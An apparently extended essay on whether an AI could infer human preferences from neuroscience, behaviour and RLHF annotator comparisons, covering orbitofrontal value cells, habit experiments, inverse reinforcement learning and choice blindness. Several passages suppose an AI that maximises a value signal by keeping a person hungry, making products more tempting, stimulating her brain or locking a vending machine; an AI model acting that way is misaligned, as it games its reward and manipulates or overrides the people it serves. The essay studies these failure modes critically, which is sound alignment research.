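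The researchers changed the range and found that the monkeys' preferences stayed the same. They concluded that something later in the circuit corrects for the rescaling. This is a good defense of a common currency in the circuit as a whole, but because the cells rescale, nobody can read an option's value from a cell's activity without knowing what else has been on offer. The cells also aren't tied to one good. According to WashU Medicine, the medical school where Padoa-Schioppa now works, the cells that track the value of grape juice will track the value of kiwi punch if that is on offer later.

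*The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*, a preprint that answers critics of the common-currency hypothesis, complicates the hypothesis by distinguishing a currency used in choosing from one used in learning, a currency for comparing options from one at a higher level, and a mechanism in the brain from the representation economists use. These distinctions may well rescue the hypothesis from cases in which people act without consulting a value or are swayed by context. But an AI designer who hoped that "preference" was one quantity would then have to ask which currency it referred to.

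The dispute was still open in 2025. Rolls (2025), in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, says the region represents reward value and doesn't treat this as controversial. Orloff and Boorman (2025), in *A cognitive map subjective value space*, assume that people combine the attributes of each option into one signal, but say that nobody yet knows how. Walasek and Brown think there is no universal scale, only narrower "covering values" that depend on a person's current goals, such as how refreshing two drinks are to someone who is thirsty. Recordings from monkeys choosing juice fit this view about as well as they fit a universal scale, since a thirsty monkey has one goal, but the trade between money and faces fits the covering-values view less easily.

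### Whether subjective value is desire

Hartner grants the defenders' claim that the brain holds such a signal but denies that the signal is desire. He reports that neuroeconomists define subjective values as the average firing rates of particular groups of neurons that predict choice. Under this definition, subjective value differs from utility where people break the rules of economic theory. In the Allais paradox, for example, many people prefer a certain $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each, so no standard utility function fits both preferences. Subjective value still fits both, because it is defined by firing rates that predict choice.

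Hartner tries several ways of matching the neuroeconomic account of choice to everyday psychology. If desire is subjective value, then a monkey choosing between grapes, bananas and raisins has a desire for each, including those it leaves behind, so having a desire doesn't explain the choice. If desire is utility, people often fail to do what they most desire, as the Allais paradox shows. If subjective values are more like beliefs about how good the options are, then they aren't desires, which are supposed to move people to act on their beliefs.

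The last difficulty Hartner raises is with direction of fit, the idea that a belief is supposed to match the world while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. He thinks this contrast is too vague to explain why people choose as they do, and that anyone who added enough exceptions to make it accurate would no longer be describing common sense. The activity of an offer value cell, for example, can be accurate or inaccurate about what the drink is worth to the monkey, like a belief, but it also helps bring about the choice, like a desire.

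Some of this is less damaging than Hartner suggests. We would ordinarily say that Anna wants tea but wants coffee more, and explain her choice by the stronger desire, which is close to what the cells are supposed to do. He also objects that scientists reached subjective value through economics rather than folk psychology, but physicists didn't reach electromagnetic radiation by analysing the everyday concept of light, and light still reduces to it. Direction of fit is the better objection, because it concerns what a desire is rather than how scientists found the signal. Hartner says he is not arguing for eliminativism, only that beliefs and desires play no part in this science's explanations of choice. That would make desire like weeds, which exist but are not a scientific kind, rather than like demons, which don't exist.

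The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli doubts that the brain could supply the one correct notion of utility. Economists already distinguished decision utility, which they infer from choices, from experienced utility, which is how good an outcome feels. Glimcher proposed a "hard" utility that scientists could measure in neurons, which Fumagalli critically calls "true" utility. According to Petracca, Fumagalli makes a compelling case that this neural notion has added degrees of freedom without clarifying the two older ones. If measurements of a person's neurons, choices and feelings rank three different options highest, someone still has to decide which measure to follow, and measuring the neurons more precisely will not settle that. Petracca adds that defining economic choice by what orbitofrontal cells do would exclude many ordinary choices, such as picking up a bottle of wine and reading the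 label before deciding.

### What an AI system would pursue

Designing an AI system to raise this signal would rely on three separate claims: that the signal predicts what a person will choose, that it is what "preference" means, and that raising it is good for the person.

The evidence that neural value signals predict choices is fairly good, at least for simple choices between a few goods, but it is weaker for close calls. Padoa-Schioppa (2013), in *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions*, found that when monkeys were nearly indifferent, chance fluctuations in their offer value cells did not explain which juice they took. Part of the variation came from a tendency to repeat the previous choice. A monkey that takes A because it took A last time has not shown that it values A more, though the usual choice model would assign A a slightly higher reward.

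A signal that predicts choices is not necessarily what "preference" means, though it might be if a preference is simply whatever leads to choice. Designers who infer rewards from behaviour want to separate what Anna wants from what she grabs in a hurry, but a signal defined by its ability to predict choices will presumably be stronger for whatever she grabs. Hayden and Niv describe a related problem. Directing a person's attention to an item can make her choose it more often without making it worth more, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes along with her choices. To show that some cells follow value and not merely preference, a researcher would need a case where the two differ, but there is no measure of value outside choice that could identify one. For the same reason, a designer could not use the cells to find out which of Anna's choices were mistakes.

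The claim that raising the signal is good for the person has the least support. Subjective value is nearer to "wanting" than to "liking", as Hayden and Niv acknowledge. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* points out, in discussing food, that the economic term refers to what someone chooses, not to conscious pleasure. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that choice and pleasure coincide if people want what they will enjoy and enjoy what they choose, but in addiction, for example, they do not.

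An AI system told to maximize the signal could also do so in ways that help nobody. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, let monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys had their fill of one reward, both their choices and the cells' responses showed its value falling. The system could therefore keep the signal for food high by keeping Anna hungry. Since the cells adjust to the range on offer, it could raise their response to a mediocre lunch by ensuring she had not recently been offered a good one. It could also stimulate her brain directly, which in monkeys changed choices without improving the juice.

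A more careful designer would use the signal only to rank the options Anna already has, taking her hunger and her menu as given. The system would then gain nothing by starving her. But in the easy cases, where the signal predicts her choices well, the system could get the same ranking by watching what she picks.

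## Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed control: whether behaviour reveals one reward

Anna's choices show what she wants only if her wants produce them. Many psychologists and neuroscientists think that at least three processes produce behaviour, that these processes can favour different actions at the same moment, and that only one of them selects actions by predicting their results. If they are right, an AI system that fits a single reward function to Anna's choices would be fitting it to the combined output of several processes.

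### Three ways to choose an action

Pavlovian control is named after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs came to salivate at signals that food was coming. An animal learns which cues predict food and which predict harm, but its response to them is built in. It approaches cues for food, and freezes or backs away from cues for harm, whether or not this helps. The rats that kept returning to an electrified rod may be an extreme case.

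Habitual control relies on a stored number for each action, Q(a), which sums up how well the action has turned out so far. After each attempt the number moves towards r, the reward just received:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and the term in brackets is the gap between received and predicted reward, on which Schroeder built his theory of desire. Suppose that Anna buys crisps from a machine at work whenever she is hungry, that each packet then gives her a reward of 2, and that α is 0.5. The stored value of pressing the crisps button rises from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and settles near 2. One day she comes to the machine after a large lunch. The stored value is still about 2, because it is attached to pressing the button and holds no information about crisps or lunch. It will fall to about 1 only after she has bought another packet and got no reward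 from it.

Goal-directed control forecasts what each action will lead to and adds up the value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

V(a) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given a) × R(outcome)

If the machine delivers nine times out of ten, pressing the button is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to Anna when she is hungry. After lunch R(crisps) is 0, so V drops to 0 immediately, before she goes near the machine. Forecasting takes more work, because she has to know what each button does and think it through. This is the usual explanation of why a brain would have habits as well. Researchers often call forecasting "model-based", because it needs a model of what leads to what, and call learning by stored values "model-free". Many treat "model-free" and "habitual" as the same thing, which may be a mistake.

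### Testing for habits in rats and people

An animal that acts on stored values and one that acts on forecasts behave differently when an outcome suddenly loses its value. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that the psychologists Adams and Dickinson based on this difference. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then spoil the pellets, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by giving them pellets followed by a drug that makes them sick. Finally, they put the rats back with the lever but deliver no food. If they delivered pellets, even a rat that acted on stored values could learn the pellets' new value by eating them, and would soon stop pressing.

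After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a spoiled food than for one they still like, so they must be using what they know about the outcome. After long training they keep pressing, and psychologists conclude that the lever press has become a habit. But a rat may keep pressing either because its habit is strong or because it is poor at predicting outcomes, and the test's single score doesn't separate the two. De Wit and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to interpret studies in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or addictions do badly on similar tests.

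Evidence that long training creates habits in people is mixed. In a 2009 study of 31 participants, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised for three days, unlike those who had practised for one, kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. De Wit and colleagues later tried five times to produce habits through extra practice and failed each time.

| Experiment | People | What they did | Amount of practice compared | How the outcome lost its value |
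|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Pressed a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Experimenter disconnected one wrist |
| 1B | 72 | Pressed a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenter removed one earpiece |
| 2 | 43 | Pressed a key to win coins | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Participants heard that some coins now cost points |
| 3A | 64 | Pressed a key for M&Ms or Fritos | 16 minutes, or 96 minutes over three days | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
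| 3B | 51 | Pressed a key for M&Ms or popcorn | One session, or six over three days | As in 3A |

In the shock experiment, responses fell by an average of 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and 2 points for the other one, and extra practice made no reliable difference. In the noise experiment, the group with 48 trials showed a hint of habit, but the group with 96 did not. In experiment 3A, which closely followed Tricomi's procedure, the longer-trained group pressed 8,642 times on average, against 1,897 for the other group. Both groups still cut back on the snack they had filled up on, and the data favoured the hypothesis of no practice effect by about four to one.

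These failures don't show that people lack habits. Three days of pressing a key is very little compared with years of buying crisps, and someone who has just watched an experimenter unplug an electrode is unlikely to respond out of habit. More recent experiments have had more success in producing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports that people who played a phone game for longer became less sensitive to the loss of an outcome's value. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responses within about an hour. However, the researchers had to exclude roughly half the participants in one experiment and 30% in the next, and they have not yet checked whether the result correlates with people's everyday habits.

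Also in the phone study, people whose learning looked more model-free were more likely to be goal-directed when the outcome lost its value, contrary to the theory. This finding was exploratory and may not hold up. If it does, the stored-value rule is a poor account of what makes habits rigid.

### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task in which stored values and forecasts favour opposite choices. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. Each round began with a choice between two symbols. Say the left symbol led to a green pair of options 70% of the time and a red pair 30% of the time, and the right symbol did the reverse. The participant then chose one option from the pair and won either money or nothing. Each option's chance of winning drifted between 25% and 75%,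 so participants had to keep learning.

Now suppose that a participant picks the left symbol, lands on the red pair against the odds, and wins. Let every value start at 0.5, the win count as 1 and α be 0.5. By the stored-value rule in its simplest form, the left symbol rises to 0.75 and the right symbol stays at 0.5, so she should pick left again. By the forecast, what has gone up to 0.75 is the red option, and red is easiest to reach from the right:

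- left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

So she should switch. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives a fuller stored-value rule for this task, in which the stored value of the second option also serves as a reward for choosing the symbol that came before it. This makes learning smoother, but the rule still takes no account of which symbol usually leads where.

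The participants seemed to use both stored values and forecasts. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected if they used stored values, and this effect was weaker after an unlikely transition, as expected if they used forecasts. When Daw and colleagues modelled each person's choices as a weighted mixture, the median weight was 61% on stored values and 39% on forecasts. People varied a lot, and only seven of the 17 individually showed both effects clearly.

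Researchers had linked one signal in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, to stored-value learning alone. But Daw and colleagues found in brain scans that it also reflected forecasts, more strongly in people whose choices relied more on forecasting. They took this as evidence against two wholly separate systems.

*Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that the original version of the task gave people little incentive to forecast, so the 39% may reflect the payoffs more than the brain. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When models matter* that people shift between the two strategies according to what the environment demands. If so, a designer cannot measure the weights once and apply them in another setting.

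The other, more basic weakness is that many participants may have misunderstood the game, as Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) suspected in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. Their poster *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018) describes an early version of the study in which 21 people played with magic carpets and 24 with spaceships, and a story explained why the trip sometimes ended in the wrong place. With fuller instructions, people chose almost entirely by forecasting. Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated players who only forecast but had the wrong idea of the game, and the standard analysis classed them as using a mixture of strategies.

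A participant might think one of the symbols is unlucky. If she wins after choosing it, she decides it is less unlucky than she thought and chooses it again, whichever pair she landed on. Her behaviour looks like stored-value learning, but she is forecasting from a false belief. Feher da Silva and Hare found evidence that many participants misunderstand the task, and in a preprint of the paper they argued that a split into model-free and model-based is too simple to explain what people do in it.

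This undermines the 61% figure but not the rat results, since confusing instructions can't explain the rats' behaviour. It also does little to help a designer who wants to infer rewards. If people have one planner with muddled beliefs rather than two controllers, she still has to estimate what people believe before she can tell what they want, as with the woman and her umbrella.

### Pressing for rewards and freezing at threats

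Psychologists use go/no-go tasks to look for Pavlovian control in people. In these tasks, the right response to a picture is sometimes to press a button and sometimes to hold still. Some pictures offer a chance to win money and others a chance to avoid losing it, which makes four combinations. A learner that relied only on stored values should find all four equally easy. People typically find it easier to press for a win than to hold still for one, and easier to hold still to avoid a loss than to press.

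Modellers capture this by adding a bonus to pressing when the picture signals a possible win, and a penalty when it signals a possible loss. Suppose a participant has learned that holding still for a win is worth 1 more than pressing. Under the usual choice model, she correctly holds still 73% of the time. If the bonus for pressing is 0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.5 and she holds still 62% of the time, although she knows the correct answer just as well.

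The bias might instead be a belief that people bring to the task, since outside the laboratory getting something good usually takes action and danger often calls for keeping still. If so, it should fade with enough practice at the task, which a built-in response need not do.

### Crisps after lunch

Suppose all three controllers are real. Anna has had enough crisps and is standing at a machine that sells crisps and water. The crisp packet has a tempting picture on it.

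| | Crisps | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed value | 0 | 1 |
| Habitual value | 2 | 1 |
| Pavlovian bonus from the picture | 1 | 0 |
| Total, with the goal-directed and habitual values at half weight each | 2 | 1 |

The totals differ by 1, so Anna takes the crisps 73% of the time. A designer who assumes that a single planner makes her choices will infer that crisps are worth 1 more to her than water. But her goal-directed value for water is 1 higher than for crisps, and if goal-directed values alone governed her choices, she would take the crisps only 27% of the time.

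More choices of the same kind make the designer more confident in her wrong estimate without correcting it. The margin of error is about 0.44 either way after 100 choices and about 0.04 after 10,000.

It may help to observe Anna's choices when the picture on the packet is hidden. The totals are then equal, and she takes the crisps half the time. No fixed value for crisps fits both 73% and 50%, which should make the designer suspicious. But the designer can keep the single planner by supposing that Anna likes seeing the picture, which makes a packet with a visible picture worth 1 more to her. This fits all the choices perfectly, and the designer could add anything else that sways Anna to the reward function in the same way.

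### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning had a version of this problem from the start. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) described all the reward functions under which a given pattern of behaviour is optimal, and Songhwai Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* goes through the proof. Behaviour is optimal when, in every situation, the action taken leads on average to situations at least as good as those any other action would lead to. A reward of zero for everything always meets this condition, because it makes all situations equally good.

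Suppose Anna walks to the kitchen every morning at eleven. A reward of 1 for coffee, a reward of 100 for coffee, or a reward for standing in the kitchen would each explain this. The difference between 1 and 100 doesn't matter as long as nothing else is at stake. To tell whether she wants the coffee or the kitchen, we could move the coffee machine into the hall and see where she goes. Watching people in enough different environments can settle questions like this, provided that they always choose optimally. The noisy choice model also rules out a reward of zero for everything, since it predicts that Anna would then wander at random. Both conclusions depend on an assumption about how what she wants leads to what she does.

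Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They described a person as a reward function and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases and errors. They assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation and only has to split that behaviour into planner and reward.

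It cannot do this, because every reward function fits. Here are four ways to split the behaviour of someone who always buys crisps.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Crisps are good | She wants crisps and gets them |
| Picks the worst option | Crisps are bad | She hates crisps and gets them every time |
| Ignores rewards and produces her actual behaviour | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
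| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is exactly what she wants |

The pair with the reversed planner is the most troubling. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner p as the planner that does with any reward R what p would do with −R. Given −R, the reversed planner therefore does exactly what p does with R. This is true whether she is hungry or full and whether the picture is hidden or showing, so no experiment on her behaviour can tell the two pairs apart. An assistant that settled on the reversed pair would try to keep her from what she likes. Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt an earlier result to show that if nothing is known about the planner, then for any policy an AI system adopts, some candidate reward makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst it could have adopted.

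### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The last two pairs in the table are simpler still, because any pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and these contain almost nothing else.

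A sensible account of a person also has to include where she goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. To work out what those people really wanted, we would have to know how much of each offer was due to the digits. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what counts as a mistake, and they may change their minds when someone argues with them or asks the questions in another order. Separating wants from errors therefore requires assumptions that the behaviour itself does not provide.

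Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex, and they support this with examples like the chocolate and the wine. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. They rule out such languages as unreasonable, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable one. The result about reversal is firmer, since it requires only that a language can express a minus sign in little code.

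The obvious reason to reject the reversed planner is that people are, on the whole, fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, but they call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which cannot be learned from behaviour alone. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share many such assumptions. Assuming that people are fairly competent rules out someone who gets everything backwards, but not someone who is competent in general and gets things backwards at the vending machine. It therefore does not help decide whether Anna is such a person or just likes crisps.

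Researchers have tried assumptions that are weaker than "people choose well, with some random error" but still limit how choices can relate to preferences. Owain Evans and colleagues showed that the random-error model fails when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, because the model treats the repeated mistake as a preference. They inferred people's preferences along with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another approach trains a network to model a person's planning, starting close to the random-error model and adapting to the person's systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call this promising. The first approach finds only the biases that researchers thought to include, and the second depends on people's behaviour being close to the random-error model. Both could still be useful, because people's behaviour probably is close to that model most of the time.

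### Looking inside the planner

A brain contains more information than its behaviour shows. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and only an unlikely pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and thinks, from the odds, that she will win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and thinks, from his manner, that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet each leads to the same call. If we could inspect the procedure in her head, we might find that it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above half, which would suggest that she wants the money.

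That works only if we know that the part we labelled "estimate from the cards" really is such an estimate. In a brain, we have to work out what each part does, and experiments on control show how hard that is. For example, the striatal signal that was thought to reflect stored values turned out to reflect forecasts too.

In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser nevertheless hoped that neuroscience could find a person's real values. Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, was looking for a starting point for coherent extrapolated volition. People do not seem to have a utility function, because their choices break the rules of rational choice. He suggested that this might be because three valuation systems, the Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed, contribute to every choice. If on reflection we would reject the outputs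 of the first two, and the goal-directed system's values were orderly enough, those values might be the person's utility function.

This suggestion has much in its favour. Goal-directed values change when a person learns something relevant, while a habit changes only after she has acted on it and been disappointed. When Anna takes the crisps after lunch and then wonders why, it is natural to say that she wanted the water. The suggestion would also let a designer use a fragmented kind, since she could ignore the Pavlovian and habitual fragments.

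But the goal-directed system may not have values of its own. Its forecasts require a number R for each outcome, and that number may come from Pavlovian reactions. The rats in the devaluation experiment stopped working for pellets that had made them ill, and recoiling from such food is about as built-in a reaction as an animal has. If the values in the system's forecasts come from reactions like this, a designer who discarded everything Pavlovian would also lose many of those values.

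Goal-directed values can also be the worse guide. Suppose Anna orders her groceries for the week just after lunch. Crisps are worth 0 to her at that moment, and people are not always good at imagining being hungry when they are full. Her stored value of 2, built up over many hungry afternoons, is a better estimate of what crisps will be worth to her on Thursday. Other habits reflect values that no forecast would reveal. Someone who calls her mother every Sunday without thinking about it may get nothing from most of the calls, but would still be upset if an AI system classed them as a mistake. Someone who recoils from a business offer she can't fault may have noticed something she has not yet put into words.

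Muehlhauser's test was what we would reject on reflection, and this test supports his preference for the goal-directed system more than any fact about the brain does. There is no particular reason to expect reflection to approve everything one controller does and nothing the others do. Anna might disown her habit of buying crisps and keep the Sunday calls. Her values are then whatever survives reflection, which is close to what Alexander called a tendency in reflective equilibrium, and the division into controllers only helps to explain why she sometimes acts against them.

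The forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* argues more generally that a complex enough utility function can always model a person's preferences, but that the model may mislead its users instead of helping them. Utility functions suit the design of an AI because we want it to be predictable and stable. It is less clear that they suit people, since how much Anna values crisps, for example, depends on lunch.

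How much this matters depends on what the AI system is allowed to do. A system that maximised Anna's total score could raise it by making the picture more tempting. If the bonus rose from 1 to 2, she would take the crisps 88% of the time, and the system's measure of how well it served her would go up. Armstrong and Mindermann describe manipulative advertising in these terms, and count it as overriding people's preferences. A system that maximised only her goal-directed values would also have a reason to interfere, by hiding the packet or locking the machine. On Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, leaving her to make mistakes that the system could prevent would count as overriding her preferences. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet include anything like self-determination, though someone who wants water and reaches for crisps may also want to make the choice themselves.

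## Preferences formed when the question is asked: the comparisons that train language models

Someone who watches Anna at a vending machine cannot easily separate what she wants from what the packet tempts her to take. Companies that train chatbots mostly ask people directly. An annotator, a person paid to judge a system's outputs, reads two answers to the same prompt and clicks on the one she prefers. The method assumes that her click expresses a preference she already has. But psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for one, and that how the question is asked can affect which preference they form.

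### From clicks to a trained model

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers first fit the reward model to these clicks. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Using the choice model, engineers calculate how probable the network makes each click that an annotator actually made. They then adjust the network to reduce this loss:

loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

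If the network scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point below, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so the pairs it gets wrong influence the adjustment most.

Once the engineers have fitted the reward model, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators never see most of these answers, so the reward model predicts what they would have clicked. Its predictions get worse for answers unlike those it was trained on, so engineers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour.

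Human comparisons are now one of several training signals, alongside tasks whose answers software can check. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also describes training on preferences that another language model generates, and direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Some developers write a rubric, a list of criteria such as correctness and relevance. An AI judge scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

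The weights may still come from people's choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, a language model drafted criteria from examples of what users chose, and researchers then fitted the weights to users' choices. The fitted version predicted clear preferences 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without this fitting. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that human preferences also remain central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

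### Different questions, different preferences

Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 20% chance of $50. Many people would rather play the first but put a higher price on the second. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported preference reversals of this kind in 1971. A common explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when they name a price, but focus more on the chance of winning when they choose. A reward function fitted to their choices would rank the first bet higher, while one fitted to their prices would rank the second higher. It isn't obvious that either way of asking is neutral.

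An arbitrary number can also affect what people will pay. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars, for wine or chocolate, and then asked for the most they would pay. People with high digits offered more, but they still offered more for a better wine than for an ordinary one. In another experiment, an arbitrary first price influenced how much money people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise, but they still wanted more for a long noise than a short one. In 2003, Ariely and his co-authors called this "coherent arbitrariness", because each person's answers fitted together as if they came from stable preferences, although the starting point was arbitrary. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues later found much weaker effects in similar experiments, so the starting point may matter less than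 the original results suggest.

An annotator could also be consistent in this way. She might come to prefer short answers because the first few short ones she saw happened to be good, and then apply that preference to everything else.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they often gave confident reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In later experiments on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

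In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on 50 people doing an annotation task. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some pairs, a second page showed the answer they had chosen and asked why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, that page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had chosen a sensible answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The second page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

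We can learn less about training data from this experiment than Wu suggests. Annotation software records the click and does not swap the answers afterwards, so the label would be the participant's own choice. Participants may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, but they may still have had good reasons for picking it. Some probably noticed the swaps and kept quiet, since 40% showed some awareness of them. But the experiment does suggest that annotators' explanations are poor evidence of why they clicked, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct the labels by asking for reasons.

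### Whether there is a preference underneath

The psychologist Nick Chater later worked with Johansson on a study in which people went on to favour faces they had been wrongly told they chose. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), Chater concluded that people have no stored beliefs or preferences beneath their answers. On his view, the brain improvises each answer along with the reasons for it, and people are fairly consistent because they build on what they remember saying and doing before. If he is right, "preference", in the sense of a standing state that exists before anyone asks about it, refers to nothing, just as "demon" does. People still make judgments when asked, though, and a reward model can be fitted to those.

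In the 1990s the economist Charles Plott defended the opposite view, the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people respond impulsively in unfamiliar situations, and that practice, feedback and real stakes bring out preferences they had all along. This is plausible for bets, which most people rarely have to price. But in 1979 Plott and David Grether had tested whether preference reversals would disappear when people played for real money, and the reversals persisted.

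Both views allow answers to become stable with experience, so stability cannot decide between them. A better test would be to start people at different prices. If experience uncovers a preference, their answers should end up about the same, whereas they may stay apart if each answer builds on the last. Ariely and his co-authors reported that experience with the noises did not reduce the effect of the starting price. This supports Chater's view, at least about things that nobody is used to pricing. It is weaker evidence about Anna's coffee, which she has drunk every morning for years. An annotator comparing two summaries of an unfamiliar legal case is probably more like the people pricing noises.

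### When the order of the answers matters

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Suppose order similarly affects annotators comparing chatbot answers, so that they choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when B comes first.

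| What annotators see | How often they choose A | Fitted r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 60% | 0.41 |
| B first | 40% | −0.41 |
| Each order equally often | 50% | 0 |
| A first in three comparisons out of four | 55% | 0.20 |

If the software shows each order equally often, A wins half the time, and the reward model can fit this result only by giving both answers the same score. It would learn the same from annotators who clicked at random, so its scores imply indifference even though annotators leaned towards a different answer in each order. If the software happens to show A first more often, the reward model will score A higher because of the layout.

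An engineer could reply that 0 is the right answer because annotators favour whatever they read first, and a model with a bonus of 0.41 for coming first fits the data perfectly. That may well be true, but it assumes that order is only a source of error. Suppose that A is blunt and B is gentle. Someone who reads A first may find B evasive, while someone who reads B first may find A rude. The order would then change which considerations they have in mind, and there may be no preference independent of order for the 0 to measure.

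Developers who use AI judges often run into this case. According to *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), they commonly ask the judge about each pair in both orders and record a tie if its verdicts conflict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that three fairly small models gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of 1,120 pairs. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that preference datasets rarely allow ties, so human annotators often cannot record one.

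Order effects are harder to measure in people, who may remember their first answer when the same pair is reversed. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, left out the test for this reason. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined the best large dataset, which comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of 137,293 votes. This offers some reassurance, since the answer shown first would win 60% in the example above. But they say that the published data are balanced by construction, which might hide an order effect, and opposite effects on different questions would cancel out. Order clearly matters in some tasks. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary moved people's attitudes more when they read it before other users' reviews than after.

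### Asking annotators twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also reports a simpler check, in which ten people came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. These should have been fairly easy cases, since the questions were the participants' own and the researchers had picked pairs whose answers differed substantially.

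The 68% could arise in very different ways. Someone who picks her favoured answer with probability p each time repeats her choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.8, that is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. But she would also repeat her choice 68% of the time if she had a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and tossed a coin in the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is 0.68. In the first case every click carries some information about her preferences, while in the second most clicks carry none. We cannot tell from the overall figure which is happening, though the difference between "much" and "slightly" suggests that some preferences are firmer than others.

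Ghafouri and colleagues argue that reward modellers should care whether an answer reflects a real preference. They call an answer that doesn't a non-attitude. The term goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

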